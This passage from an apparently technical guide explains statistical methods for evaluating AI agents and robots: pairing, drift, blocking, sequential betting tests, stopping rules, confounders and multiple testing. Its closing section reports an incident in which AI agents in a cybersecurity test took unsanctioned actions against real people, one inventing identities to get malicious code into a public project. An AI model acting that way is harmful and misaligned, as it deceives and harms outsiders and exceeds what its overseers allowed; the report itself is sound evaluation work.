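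Differences are often less alike within a family than the scores themselves, since a family that is hard for both agents lowers both scores and drops out of the subtraction. Suppose the intraclass correlation is 0.3 for each agent's scores but 0.1 for the differences. The table gives the standard error of the 6-point gain in percentage points:

| | Independent jobs | Clustered by family |
|---|---|---|
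| Unpaired | 3.7 | 7.2 |
| Paired | 2.8 | 3.9 |

Pairing removes nearly half of the clustered standard error. But with the multiplier for 20 clusters, 2.09, the interval for the gain runs from −2.1 to 14.1 points, so the evaluators can't yet say that the new agent is better on other families. To estimate the gain in real use, they should compute it separately for routine and hard jobs and weight the two results as they would weight the scores.

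### An unchanged robot that seemed to change

Pairing works because a job stays the same whichever agent attempts it. But conditions change between trials in a physical test, and they can also change in a software test, for example if it uses live websites.

Bose and Kuang (2021), in *The Importance of A/B Testing in Robotics*, measured this drift in a laboratory at Google. Two robots moved identical foam dice from one bin to another about 33,000 times over more than five months, with the same software and machine-learning model throughout. Bose and Kuang compared the success rate in each earlier period with the rate in the last two weeks. Nobody had changed anything on purpose, so nearly all of the 95% intervals for the difference should have contained zero, but only one did. Someone who treated each period as a different model would have ranked weeks 13 and 14 best and weeks 9 and 10 worst.

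Bose and Kuang say that wear, knocks, lighting and battery charge can change results in a laboratory. They had already adjusted their intervals for differences between the human operators, so a change of staff probably doesn't explain the drift. When they sorted the same trials into groups at random instead of by date, the intervals contained zero, as expected, because random groups from one pool differ only by chance. They found the same contrast in several other robot tasks.

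More trials make the problem worse. Suppose an unchanged system succeeds 80% of the time on average, but its true rate varies between periods with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The evaluators compare two periods using the ordinary 5% test:

| Trials per period | Standard error from the formula | Actual standard error | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.7 points | 7.1 points | 12% |
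| 1,000 | 1.8 points | 4.6 points | 45% |
| 10,000 | 0.6 points | 4.3 points | 80% |

Each period is a cluster, so a comparison of last month's system with this month's has only one cluster per system, no matter how many trials were run.

Bose and Kuang recommend running the baseline again alongside every new system, assigning trials to systems at random, and reporting the difference in success rate. They consider a system's absolute success rate less informative because it depends to an unknown degree on conditions at the time. Repeating the baseline requires extra trials, but several new systems can share one baseline if they run at the same time. Drift cancels out of the difference only if it affects both systems equally. If dim light harms one robot policy (the program that turns sensor readings into movements) more than another, the difference between them will vary from day to day.

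### When pooling reverses the result

Running both systems in the same period is not enough if their shares of the trials change along the way. In this invented case, evaluators ran mostly the old policy on an easy day and mostly the new one on a hard day:

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy day | 34 of 40 (85%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Hard day | 4 of 10 (40%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Both days pooled | 38 of 50 (76%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |

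The new policy did better on both days, yet it looks 18 points worse when the two days are pooled, because four fifths of its trials fell on the hard day. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. An ordinary test on the pooled totals gives a p-value of about 0.06, close to the usual threshold for declaring the new policy worse.

The Mantel-Haenszel method compares the policies within each day and then combines the comparisons. It uses odds, meaning successes divided by failures. An odds ratio above 1 favours the new policy:

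odds ratio = Σ (new successes × old failures / trials that day) / Σ (new failures × old successes / trials that day)

The easy day adds 9 × 6/50 = 1.08 to the numerator and 1 × 34/50 = 0.68 to the denominator. The hard day adds 20 × 6/50 = 2.40 to the numerator and 20 × 4/50 = 1.60 to the denominator. The ratio is 3.48/2.28, or about 1.5. The pooled totals give (29 × 12)/(21 × 38), or 0.44.

The adjustment removes the false evidence that the new policy is worse, but these 100 trials don't establish that it is better. The 95% interval for the adjusted ratio runs from about 0.5 to 5.0, and the matching Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel significance test gives a p-value of about 0.5. Bose and Kuang used the same method with operators in place of days, which prevents a careful operator who happened to run more of one period's trials from making that period look better.

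The method can't compare two policies that never ran on the same day, because a day with trials of only one policy adds zero to both sums. It also can't adjust for a condition that nobody recorded. A single ratio can mislead if the new policy is much better on some days and worse on others, so evaluators should look at each day's results before combining them.

### Random order within blocks

Evaluators can prevent the reversal by running trials in blocks. A block is a set of trials run under the same temporary conditions, such as one day or one operator. Within each block, evaluators give each system the same number of trials and randomize their order. For a morning with ten trials, they could label five cards for each system, shuffle all ten together, and follow the order of the deck.

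If each policy had been run 25 times on each day with the same success rates, the pooled results would be 70% for the new policy and 62.5% for the old one. The 7.5-point difference is the average of the gains on the two days. The standard error would also fall from 10.3 points to 8.4 with the same total of 100 trials, because each policy's success rate on each day would be estimated from 25 trials instead of as few as ten.

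Strict alternation is riskier than random order. If the operator charges the battery after every second trial, the policy that goes first always gets the full battery. Flipping a coin for each trial avoids this, but by chance it could give one policy seven of the ten trials on a morning when conditions are poor. Random order also makes it harder for operators to favour a policy, provided nobody tells them which one is running.

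To draw conclusions about other days, evaluators should take one difference between the systems from each block and calculate the standard error from the spread of those differences. Two days leave only one degree of freedom, so the standard error is multiplied by 12.7 for a 95% interval, which makes the interval too wide to be useful. Ten trials on each of ten days are therefore much better than 50 on each of two. When two agents attempt the same job under the same conditions, their two trials form a block.

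### Four objects, compared one at a time

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) ran models in random order and compared them within each known condition. In this benchmark, a robot arm moves wooden spoons, towels, scissors or batteries between bins. A scheduler randomly picked which of four models ran next, and the operator didn't know which it was. Moving the camera and a bin from the same side to opposite sides changed one model's completion rate by 22 points, more than the gap between that model and the model closest to it in performance.

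PhAIL records how long each placement takes instead of only whether it succeeds. Its significance test has four steps:

1. For each object and model, plot the share of placements completed by each moment. Items the robot loses for good count as never completed.
2. For each object, find the largest vertical gap between two models' curves. This is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic.
3. Average the four gaps with equal weight.
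4. Pool the two models' episodes for each object, draw whole episodes at random into two groups of the original sizes, and repeat. The p-value is the share of draws with an average gap at least as large as the observed one.

The objects are strata, so a model does not score higher just because it ran more often with an easy object. The episodes are clusters, since all placements in one episode share a starting scene. The comparison is not paired, because Arkhangelskiy did not recreate the same starting scenes for each model.

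Arkhangelskiy drew smaller samples from the results to see how many episodes the test needs. The test reached an 80% detection rate for two of the three close pairs of models, one at 25 episodes per model and object and the other at 30. For the closest pair, it reached only 63% at 30 episodes. Comparing the share of placements finished within 30 or 60 seconds did not reach an 80% detection rate for any close pair.

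These detection rates are probably too high, because the resampling treats the gap in the collected data as the true gap, although part of it is chance. For the closest pair, the test on all the data gave a p-value of 0.12, which is weak evidence that the two models differ at all.

Unlike a comparison of success rates, the test detects any difference between two curves, even if neither model is better overall. The model ACT ranked third of four by average completion time, but first by the chance of beating a human operator to a placement. Its curve crosses those of the two leading models, so the test can show that ACT differs from them but not which model to prefer. An evaluator who needs a winner has to choose a score in advance.

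### Looking at the results too often

All the intervals and tests above assume that nobody used the results to decide when to stop. But evaluators often run some trials, test the difference, and run more if it isn't yet significant.

At a single planned look, a 5% test declares a difference between two equally good systems 5% of the time. If evaluators look repeatedly and stop as soon as the result crosses the threshold, the false positive rate rises, because they keep any false alarm but test again after a correct "no difference". In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated this rate for evenly spaced looks at normally distributed data. It is 8% with two looks, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 25% with 20. Five looks give a lower rate than the 23% from five independent tests because each look reuses the earlier data, so the errors overlap.

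Early stopping also exaggerates the observed difference. After a fifth of the planned trials, the standard error is √5, or about 2.2, times its final size, so the observed difference has to be 2.2 times as large to pass the same significance threshold. The comparisons that stop there are mostly those whose early results were inflated by chance.

If evaluators plan to check the results exactly five times, they can test at the 1% level each time, which keeps the overall chance of a false positive to at most 5%. Dividing the error rate this way makes each test much stricter than necessary when they want to check after every trial.

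### Betting against the null hypothesis

An anytime-valid test keeps its false positive rate below the stated level however often evaluators look and whenever they stop. One way to build such a test is to bet against the null hypothesis, which here is the claim that the new system is no better than the old one. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1. Before each pair of trials, one per system, the gambler chooses a stake ξ between 0 and 1:

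money after the pair = money before × [1 + ξ × (new score − old score)]

With a stake of 0.5, the money grows by half when only the new system succeeds, falls by half when only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same. If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler at best breaks even on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20. If more than one gambler in 20 reached $20 and stopped, the average across all gamblers would exceed the $1 each started with. Evaluators who declare the new system better once the money reaches $20 therefore have a false positive rate of at most 5%. They can change the stake after every pair, as long as they set it before seeing the next result.

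The number of pairs needed depends heavily on the difference in success rates. With rates of 92% and 56%, the best constant stake is 0.8, and the money typically reaches $20 after about 18 pairs. With rates of 86% and 80% on separate jobs, it takes about 470 pairs. If both agents attempt the same jobs, with the proportions in the table at the start of this section, it takes only about 260.

### Trials saved on robots

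*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces STEP, a sequential test for pass-or-fail results that doesn't use betting. The evaluators fix a maximum number of trials, and STEP divides the 5% error rate equally among them. With a maximum of 500, each trial can add 0.01 percentage points of risk. Before testing starts, a program calculates which combinations of successes would justify stopping after each trial, based on how likely each combination is if the two policies are equally good. Evaluators can stop at any point up to the maximum but can't raise it later, so STEP is not anytime-valid.

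In simulations, STEP kept the false positive rate at 5%, while repeating a standard test as the results came in pushed the rate above 5%. STEP needed up to 40% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. On a real towel-folding task, the two policies succeeded in 56% and 92% of their 50 trials, and STEP with its maximum set at 200 trials would have stopped after 21 trials per policy. On a task with success rates of 68% and 76%, it reached no decision after 100 trials per policy. Snyder and colleagues estimate that the maximum would need to be set at about 500 trials to reach a decision on a gap of that size.

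They also asked whether one policy was better on all three simulated tasks, and tested each task at the 1% level to keep the total error rate at 3%. That was stricter than necessary. If the claim is false, there is at least one task on which the policy isn't better, and testing that task at the 3% level limits the chance of a false claim to 3%.

N-SCORE, from Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, uses the betting method and adjusts the stake as results come in. It accepts any score between 0 and 1, including partial credit for a half-finished task. The table gives the total trials for both policies on five simulated tasks and five real ones, and counts the full plan for any task without a decision:

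| Method | Simulated robots | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 2,000 | 500 |
| STEP, pass-or-fail | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE, pass-or-fail | 1,488 | 388 |
| N-SCORE, partial credit | 598 | 286 |

N-SCORE with partial credit saved 1,402 simulated trials (70%) and 214 real ones (43%). Early stopping on pass-or-fail scores alone would have saved 512 of those simulated trials and 112 of the real ones, and partial credit saved the rest. On pass-or-fail results, STEP was faster than N-SCORE. With partial credit on the real robots, an older betting method needed 260 trials, slightly fewer than N-SCORE. The savings also depend on how many trials the fixed plan called for.

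Scoring partial credit also changes what a comparison measures. On two of the real tasks, slicing an apple and clearing litter, N-SCORE detected that one policy made more progress on average, but no method detected a difference in success rates. A buyer who needs finished jobs therefore can't conclude from the progress scores that one policy completes the task more often.

The guarantee evaluators actually get comes from Ville's inequality, which limits the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. As printed, the paper's main theorem instead limits the probability that the null hypothesis is true once the test has rejected it.

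### Stopping when the score is precise enough

Evaluators can also stop once the interval is narrow enough, whichever system is ahead. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, AISI software that does this for language-model tests, using a 97% Bayesian interval by default. In nine test runs, most with 200 items and ten attempts at each, Pilditch stopped when the interval was less than 5 points wide. This removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 points.

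The shortened run was compared with the full run on the same items, so the small change is weak evidence of how well either score would generalize to new items. Much of the saving may also come from the plan to attempt every item ten times, since repeated attempts at one item add little information about others.

This rule is safer than stopping when one system is winning, but it has a weakness for pass-or-fail scores. Their intervals are narrowest near 0% and 100%, so an early run of identical results can end the test too soon. When the estimated score is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width by five before checking it, which gives rare successes more time to appear. It has no such protection near 100%, so evaluators looking for rare failures should score a failure as 1 and a pass as 0. None of the nine runs scored low enough to trigger the protection, but Pilditch tested it separately.

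### A stopping rule does not make trials independent

Snyder and colleagues warn that betting methods rely on i.i.d. data, and STEP makes the same assumption. Optstop requires trials within a group to be interchangeable and items to appear in random order. Its statistical model accounts for repeated attempts at the same item, but none of the three methods corrects for related items, such as tasks from the same family.

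An extreme case shows how badly a valid stopping rule can fail. Suppose two agents are equally good overall, but the new one wins every job in half of the task families and loses every job in the other half. The evaluators work through one family at a time, with ten jobs in each, and bet half of their current money on the new agent before every job. The first family favours the new agent half of the time, and eight wins in a row then turn $1 into $25.60, so the false positive rate is at least 50% instead of 5%.

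The towel-folding test has a milder form of this problem. Each policy's 50 trials were ten repeats from each of five starting positions. If the positions came up in random order, stopping after 21 trials is reasonable for a claim about those five positions, but for a claim about other positions, there are only five independent results. Even if the new policy gained 36 points at every position, five bets at the maximum stake would turn $1 into only $4.65. In the task with success rates of 68% and 76%, by contrast, the researchers drew a new random configuration for each of the 100 trials per policy.

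Evaluators can solve this by placing one bet per independent unit. In the invented test, they would run both agents on all ten jobs in a family, average the scores and bet once on the difference. N-SCORE works with these averages because they lie between 0 and 1, but STEP works only with passes and failures. If conditions drift, evaluators should also run the two agents side by side in random order, so that the drift doesn't favour either one.

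Betting by family is slower than betting by job. If the new agent's true gain is 6 points and the differences have the intraclass correlation of 0.1 assumed earlier, the money would reach $20 after roughly 70 families. The evaluators have only 20 families, so they would probably finish the test without a decision.

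## Tracing failures to their causes

In the hypothetical test, 40 of the 200 trials failed. Root-cause analysis means finding which conditions or components caused those failures, so that developers know what to repair. Weights, clusters and repeated testing can change that diagnosis as much as they change the score.

### Which condition causes more failures in real use

Hard jobs account for 35 of the 40 failures, or 88%, so a developer who reads the log would start there. But half of the trials were hard, compared with a tenth of real jobs. With the same weights that corrected the score, a condition's share of the failures in real use is:

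share of failures = W × failure rate / Σ (W × failure rate)

| Condition | Failures in the test | Failure rate | Share of real use | Failures per 1,000 real jobs | Share of real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 5 | 5% | 90% | 45 | 56% |
| Hard | 35 | 35% | 10% | 35 | 44% |

Preventing every failure on routine jobs would raise the success rate in real use from 92% to 96.5%, while preventing every failure on hard jobs would raise it to 95.5%. Hard jobs are still better for studying what goes wrong, because they fail seven times as often and the log has 35 of their failures, compared with five from routine jobs.

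Five routine failures are too few to show whether routine or hard jobs cause more failures. With the design effect of 1.9 assumed earlier for routine families, the Wilson interval for the routine failure rate is 1.6% to 14.5%. If we hold the hard rate at 35%, routine jobs could produce from 29% to 79% of real failures. Routine jobs contribute 4.5 percentage points to the overall failure rate, and hard jobs contribute 3.5. The standard error of this 1-point gap is 2.8 points, the same as for the weighted score, because variances add for a difference just as they do for a sum. The evaluators would need about 30 times as many families to tell which contribution is larger.

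Only some questions about failures require sampling weights. *AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) shrank a test of whether language models can spot money laundering. One of its two datasets has 1,015,669 synthetic transactions, of which 1,251 are illicit. The researchers kept all 1,251 and sampled 2,502 legitimate transactions, favouring those that conventional classifiers rated as suspicious. A random sample of the same total size would contain about five illicit transactions, too few to study. They used Horvitz-Thompson weights to estimate performance on the full test, but not to describe errors in the sample.

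A program that flags every transaction has a precision (the share of flagged transactions that are illicit) of 33.3% in the sample and 0.123% on the full test. The language model GPT-OSS-120B did little better when its prompt included worked examples. It caught 96.4% of illicit transactions with a precision of 34.0% in the sample, or about 2,300 false alarms and 45 misses. Its weighted precision implies about 970,000 false alarms on the full test, with the same 45 misses. A developer who looked only at the sample would expect about 50 false alarms for every miss, when the full test has more than 20,000. But comparing which laundering patterns the model misses requires no weights, since the sample includes every illicit transaction.

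### Testing a suspected cause by family

Suppose the hard jobs in the invented test ask the agent to read photographs of paper forms. In five hard families the photographs are dimly lit, and the agent fails 24 of 50 trials. In the other five they are brightly lit, and it fails 11 of 50. If we treat the trials as independent, the 26-point difference has a standard error of:

√(0.48 × 0.52/50 + 0.22 × 0.78/50) ≈ 0.092

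The difference is 2.8 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.005. But the light is the same throughout each family, so the evaluators have compared five families with five others.

The intraclass correlation of 0.2 assumed earlier for hard families includes any effect of light, which the evaluators must remove. The variance between hard families was 0.2 × 0.2275 = 0.0455. Each group's failure rate is 13 points from the average of 35%, which accounts for 0.13² = 0.0169 of that variance. This leaves a variance between families of 0.0286 out of a total of 0.2106, a correlation of 0.14. The design effect is then 1 + 0.14 × 9 = 2.26, and the standard error rises to 13.8 points. Ten families in two groups give eight degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.10. The 95% interval for the effect of dim light runs from −6 to 58 points.

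Evaluators can check this without the formula by shuffling labels. Suppose the failures per family were:

- dim light: 8, 7, 4, 3 and 2
- bright light: 5, 3, 1, 1 and 1

There are 252 ways to label five of the ten families "dim". If light makes no difference, all 252 are equally likely, and 36 of them produce a gap of at least 26 points in either direction, so the p-value is 36/252, or 0.14. Even if every dim family had failed more often than every bright one, the p-value could not have been below 2/252, or 0.008. The trial-by-trial p-value of 0.005 is lower than any the shuffling test can give with ten families.

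The evaluators could learn much more from another 100 trials by varying the light within each family. If every family had five dim photographs and five bright ones, each family's difficulty would drop out of the comparison, as it does when two agents attempt the same jobs. The average variance within a family is 0.2106 − 0.0286 = 0.182, so the difference between a family's dim and bright averages has variance 0.182 × (1/5 + 1/5) = 0.073. Dividing by ten families and taking the square root gives a standard error of 8.5 points instead of 13.8. A 26-point gap would then have a p-value of about 0.01. The evaluators would need about 26 families to reach that precision with the light fixed in each family. This calculation assumes dim light does equal harm in every family. If it doesn't, the ten differences will vary more and the standard error will be larger.

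Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, used this kind of design to study what misleads language models. They wrote two misleading passages for each of 959 questions. One made a true statement about the wrong year, place or subject, and the other made a false statement about the right one, but both pointed to the same wrong answer. On questions they had answered correctly without a passage, six models switched to that wrong answer 29.3% of the time when they saw the true statement and 75.4% of the time when they saw the false one, a difference of 46.1 percentage points. Wang and colleagues resampled 489 clusters of related questions to get a 97.5% confidence interval of 41.9 to 50.0 points. They chose 97.5% because this was one of their two main comparisons, and they treat all their other results as descriptive.

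A smaller finding depended on how Wang and colleagues clustered the questions. When the models saw both the true but misleading passage and the correct one, putting the misleading passage first raised the error rate by 0.89 points, with a 95% interval of 0.33 to 1.55. The interval included zero when they also grouped questions that shared documents, which left 132 clusters.

### A difference between conditions is not yet a cause

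Even a precise difference would not prove that dim light causes failures. The dim families might also contain more handwriting. The table divides the same 100 hard trials by both properties:

| Forms | Dim light | Bright light |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 22 of 40 failed (55%) | 5 of 10 failed (50%) |
| Printed | 2 of 10 failed (20%) | 6 of 40 failed (15%) |
| All | 24 of 50 failed (48%) | 11 of 50 failed (22%) |

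Among forms of the same kind, the failure rate is only 5 points higher in dim light. Most of the 26-point gap comes from handwriting, which is a confounder. A confounder is a variable that affects the outcome and is also associated with the suspected cause. Pooling reversed a comparison in the previous section for the same reason, but here it only exaggerates a difference, which is harder to notice.

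Breaking failures down by condition, or by the stage at which a task went wrong, shows developers where to look but not what to change. In *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) followed brands through AI assistants' answers to shopping questions and recorded whether the assistant never found a brand, found it without mentioning it, or mentioned it without recommending it. They work for a marketing firm with an interest in the subject, but they acknowledge that an assistant may leave out a brand it found because the brand was irrelevant, because the list was full, or for reasons they did not separate.

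The test itself may also cause failures. Nitarach and colleagues found that their original prompts never marked which transaction the model should judge, and that 324 of the 3,753 prompts left that transaction out entirely, so they warn against blaming the errors on the models' reasoning alone. The omissions cannot explain all the false alarms, because models given worked examples still flagged 61% to 97% of the legitimate transactions that the prompts did include. Comparing prompts with and without the transaction would not isolate the effect of the omission, because the two groups also differ in other ways, such as size. Nitarach and colleagues have since released corrected prompts, and running the same models on both versions would measure the combined effect of the corrections.

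They did check a different result. A conventional classifier had an F1 score of 68.1%, which rose to 87.3% when a language model reconsidered some of the transactions the classifier had not flagged. Replacing the language model with a rule that always answers "illicit" produced the same score. Most of the improvement came from the choice of transactions to reconsider, which had relied on the true labels.

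### Varying the suspects at random

Random assignment protects against confounders that nobody has thought of. *Why did I fail?* (Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, 2022) used it to find out why a robot fails to stack one cube on another. In 20,000 simulated trials, a program randomly chose the upper cube's offset from centre (up to 3 cm in each direction), its drop height above the lower cube (0.4 to 10 cm), and the colours of both cubes. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro fitted a Bayesian network to the results, which is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each effect. The fitted network had arrows to success from the offsets and the drop height, but none from the colours.

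If the robot had handled red cubes mostly in high drops, colour would have looked like a cause of failure. Choosing each trial's conditions at random prevents such correlations, apart from chance imbalances that shrink as the number of trials grows.

The protection covers only what the program chose at random. In a second experiment, with 800,000 simulated trials, the robot dropped balls into containers. The program chose each container's type and scale, which together determined its height and width. Balls landed in 69% of bowls, 59% of plates and 25% of glasses. Glasses are both tall and narrow, so the trials give much weaker evidence about which of these properties is responsible. The fitting procedure found links between type, height, width and curvature but could not determine their direction, so Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro drew the arrows from their own knowledge. Their claim that random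 sampling makes all the relations in such a model causal seems too strong for properties that were not randomised themselves but followed from those that were.

A cause of failure found in a simulator may also have a different effect in the real world. Two real robots each made 180 stacking attempts, and their success declined at lower drop heights than the simulation had predicted.

When failures have only a few possible causes, evaluators can add or remove those causes in different combinations. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents, which write and run programs, on simulated robot tasks. They divided each task into stages, and another AI agent labelled the stage at which each failed attempt went wrong. Failures tended to occur at the first stage, but the labels alone could not explain why, so they changed the conditions on the same tasks. OpenAI's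 GPT-6 Astra solved 77% of 391 tasks when it could read the simulator's full state and restart as often as it liked, but only 30% when it had just the robot's sensors and normally no restarts. In further runs, they added one advantage at a time. Restarts helped more than exact information about the objects, and the two together closed most of the gap.

### Adjusting with a regression

Evaluators who have only an old log can try to remove a confounder by calculation. A regression for the photographed forms might be:

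failure rate = a + b × dim + c × handwritten

"Dim" and "handwritten" are 1 for families that fit the description and 0 for the others. The best fit has a = 15%, b = 5 points and c = 35 points, so the estimated effect of dim light falls from 26 points to 5. But the regression cannot show that dim light is harmless. Only one dim family has printed forms and only one bright family has handwritten ones, so the data can barely separate the effect of light from that of handwriting. With ten family averages and seven degrees of freedom, the 95% interval for b runs from about −27 to 37 points.

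The adjusted estimate is a causal effect only under assumptions that the log cannot fully confirm:

- The evaluators recorded every confounder. If nobody noted which forms were handwritten, no calculation can adjust for it.
- Both values of the suspected cause occur together with each value of the confounder. If all dim forms were handwritten and all bright ones printed, the regression could not separate the two effects.
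- The equation has the right form. This one assumes that dim light adds the same number of points to the failure rate for handwritten and printed forms.
- None of the adjustment variables is a consequence of the suspected cause. If the agent zooms in more often on dim photographs and runs out of time, adjusting for the number of zooms would hide part of the harm that dim light does.

Hossen, Kharade and colleagues (2023) show in *CARE* that inferring causes from an unadjusted log can be badly misleading. They recorded how often a robot's route planner failed and whether the robot completed its mission. Missions with more planner failures were more likely to succeed, which makes no sense as a causal effect. After they adjusted for obstacles along the route, which affected both variables, more planner failures were associated with less success.

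Hossen and colleagues developed CARE to find faulty settings in robots that may have hundreds of settings. It learns a causal diagram from logs, using an algorithm that can flag possible unmeasured common causes. Engineers add rules they know, for example that the outcome of a mission cannot change a setting chosen before it. CARE then ranks the settings by their estimated average effect on the outcome. Hossen and colleagues also checked the diagnosed causes in experiments on simulated and physical robots. These experiments are more convincing than the diagram because they don't depend on having recorded every confounder.

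### Twenty suspects and one log

A test log may record dozens of properties of each trial, from file type to time of day. Suppose evaluators test 20 independent properties at the 5% level and none of them affects the failure rate. The chance that at least one appears statistically significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

When evaluators search many properties for a cause of failure, the strongest candidate can also appear very harmful by chance. Among 20 properties with no effect, the largest apparent effect is typically about 2.1 standard errors from zero. For a property that divides the ten hard families into two groups of five, with the intraclass correlation of 0.2, that is a gap of about 34 points. If the evaluators chose dim light after checking 20 properties, its 26-point gap would be unremarkable.

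Holm's 1979 method keeps the chance of any false lead at or below 5%. The evaluators sort the p-values from smallest to largest. They compare the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, then 0.05/18 and so on. They stop at the first p-value above its threshold and count all the earlier ones as significant. The guarantee holds no matter how the tests depend on one another.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method, from 1995, allows some false leads but limits their expected share of the accepted suspects to 5%. The evaluators compare the p-value of rank k with k × 0.05/20, find the highest rank that passes, and accept every suspect up to that rank, including any that missed its own threshold. The guarantee requires tests that are independent or positively dependent in a particular way.

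In this invented case, 14 other suspects have p-values above 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |
| 6 | 0.040 | 0.0033 | 0.0150 |

Without a correction, the evaluators would pursue six suspected causes. Benjamini-Hochberg leaves four and Holm leaves one. Benjamini-Hochberg seems better for deciding what to investigate next, since a false lead only creates some extra work. Holm is safer for a public claim about what makes a system fail.

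Holm's method and Benjamini-Hochberg can disagree on real results. Chandrahas applied Holm's method to all 36 comparisons between nine models on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065. An ordinary test on the published scores gives those three gaps p-values between about 0.017 and 0.029. The other 33 comparisons have smaller p-values, so all 36 would pass Benjamini-Hochberg at 5%. All these tests are unpaired because Chandrahas had only overall scores.

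Neither correction fixes p-values that ignore clustering. If a property is constant within each hard family but unrelated to failure, a trial-by-trial test at the 5% level gives a false positive about 24% of the time. With 20 independent properties like this, Holm's method applied to those p-values would still have a 77% chance of producing at least one false positive. Evaluators have to correct each test for clustering first, then for the number of properties tested.

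Fresh trials are the most convincing check. The evaluators can use the old log to choose one suspected cause, then test only that cause at the 5% level on new families. They don't need to correct for the 19 properties they dropped, because the new trials weren't used to make the choice. The new estimate also avoids the exaggeration that comes from picking the largest gap. Splitting the old log in two also works, provided all trials from a family go into the same half.

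The new test should be large enough to detect a smaller effect than the first test suggested. With ten new families, each tested under both kinds of light, 100 trials would detect a true 26-point effect roughly three times in four, but a true 15-point effect only about one time in three.

### Failures that repeat and failures that come and go

Repeating the same trial shows whether a failure is predictable. *ROBOVAST* (Pasch, Wiest and colleagues, 2026) simulated a small wheeled robot navigating five indoor maps. It built 5,480 variants, each with its own combination of map, route, obstacles, sensor noise and software settings, and planned 20 runs of each. The tests covered safety (whether the robot came too close to obstacles), robustness (whether it lost track of its position when its sensors were unreliable) and performance (whether it strayed too far from the best path).

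| Tests | Failed runs | Failed runs in variants that failed every time | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 10,065 of 25,966 | 9,463 | 94% |
| Robustness | 5,409 of 31,450 | about 1,774 | 33% |
| Performance | 609 of 32,323 | 214 | 35% |

Pasch and colleagues conclude that most safety failures are systematic, while robustness failures are more often random. Chance cannot explain the variants that always failed. If every safety variant had the average failure rate of 39%, a variant would fail 20 times in a row with a probability of about six in a billion.

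The label "random" is less reliable. A variant that fails 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of failing all 20 runs, so most such variants would not count as systematic. An intermittent failure may also have a cause that nobody recorded, such as a delayed sensor message. The label "systematic" is uncertain too, because 20 failures out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate as low as 83%, by the Clopper-Pearson method.

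The 94% also depends on which variants Pasch and colleagues built. Many put obstacles directly in the robot's path, and nobody has weighted the variants to match real buildings. The counts cover only 25,966 of the 37,440 planned safety runs, partly because the analysis leaves out runs in which the robot failed to start. If crowded scenes caused more of those failures, the remaining runs would be easier than the full set.

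A repeatable failure can even come from the scoring rule. The safety tests measure an obstacle's size from its centre to its corner. A robot that passes more than 20 cm from the flat side of an 80 cm cube can therefore fail every time.

Twenty runs of one variant give its failure rate a margin of error of at most about 22 percentage points, if the runs are independent. That is narrow enough for Pasch and colleagues, who want to separate variants that succeed less than 20% of the time from those that succeed more than 80% of the time, but much too wide to distinguish a 5% failure rate from a 10% one.

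Knowing whether a variant fails every time or only occasionally helps developers plan the next experiment. If a variant failed 20 times out of 20 and then passes five times out of five once one obstacle is removed, luck is a very poor explanation. Even with a true failure rate of 83%, five passes in a row would happen only about once in 7,000 attempts. But if a fault appears in one run out of 20, developers need 59 clean runs after a repair before they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

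### When one failure is enough

Much of this statistical work is unnecessary when an engineer can reproduce a fault and trace its cause. Suppose the agent enters the wrong delivery date on an order. The engineer replays the trial, sees the same error, and notices that the form puts the day before the month. When the engineer swaps the two, the agent gets the date right, and changing the order back brings the error back. This proves that the fault exists and shows how it works, and an error bar would not strengthen the proof. Developers should repair a serious fault of this kind without waiting for more trials.

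The proof does not show how many of the 40 failures came from date formats, or how often users will meet the problem. Estimating those frequencies requires a representative sample and an error bar. Without a replay, a plausible explanation of a single failure is also much weaker evidence, because several explanations may fit. In one of Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's examples, a robot released a cube 5 cm above the lower cube and 1.5 cm off-centre. Their model predicted a 58% chance of success for this drop and 91% for a slightly lower one, so the explanation was that the robot had dropped the cube from too high. Moving the cube towards the centre would also have been enough, but the method reported height because its search happened to reach that answer first.

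An incident at AISI shows the difference between whether a failure can happen and how often it happens. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. In August, it reported that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, according to Scientific American. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project.

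Ten runs are ample evidence for AISI's claim, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new".

The unit for a frequency is the run, because actions within one run tend to follow from one another. The actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%, with a Wilson interval of 4.5% to 14.4%. Dividing the 19 actions by 122 runs gives an average of 15.6 actions per 100 runs, which is not the share of runs that went wrong. The 8.2% averages over seven models, five of which took no such action, so it is not the rate for Mythos 5.

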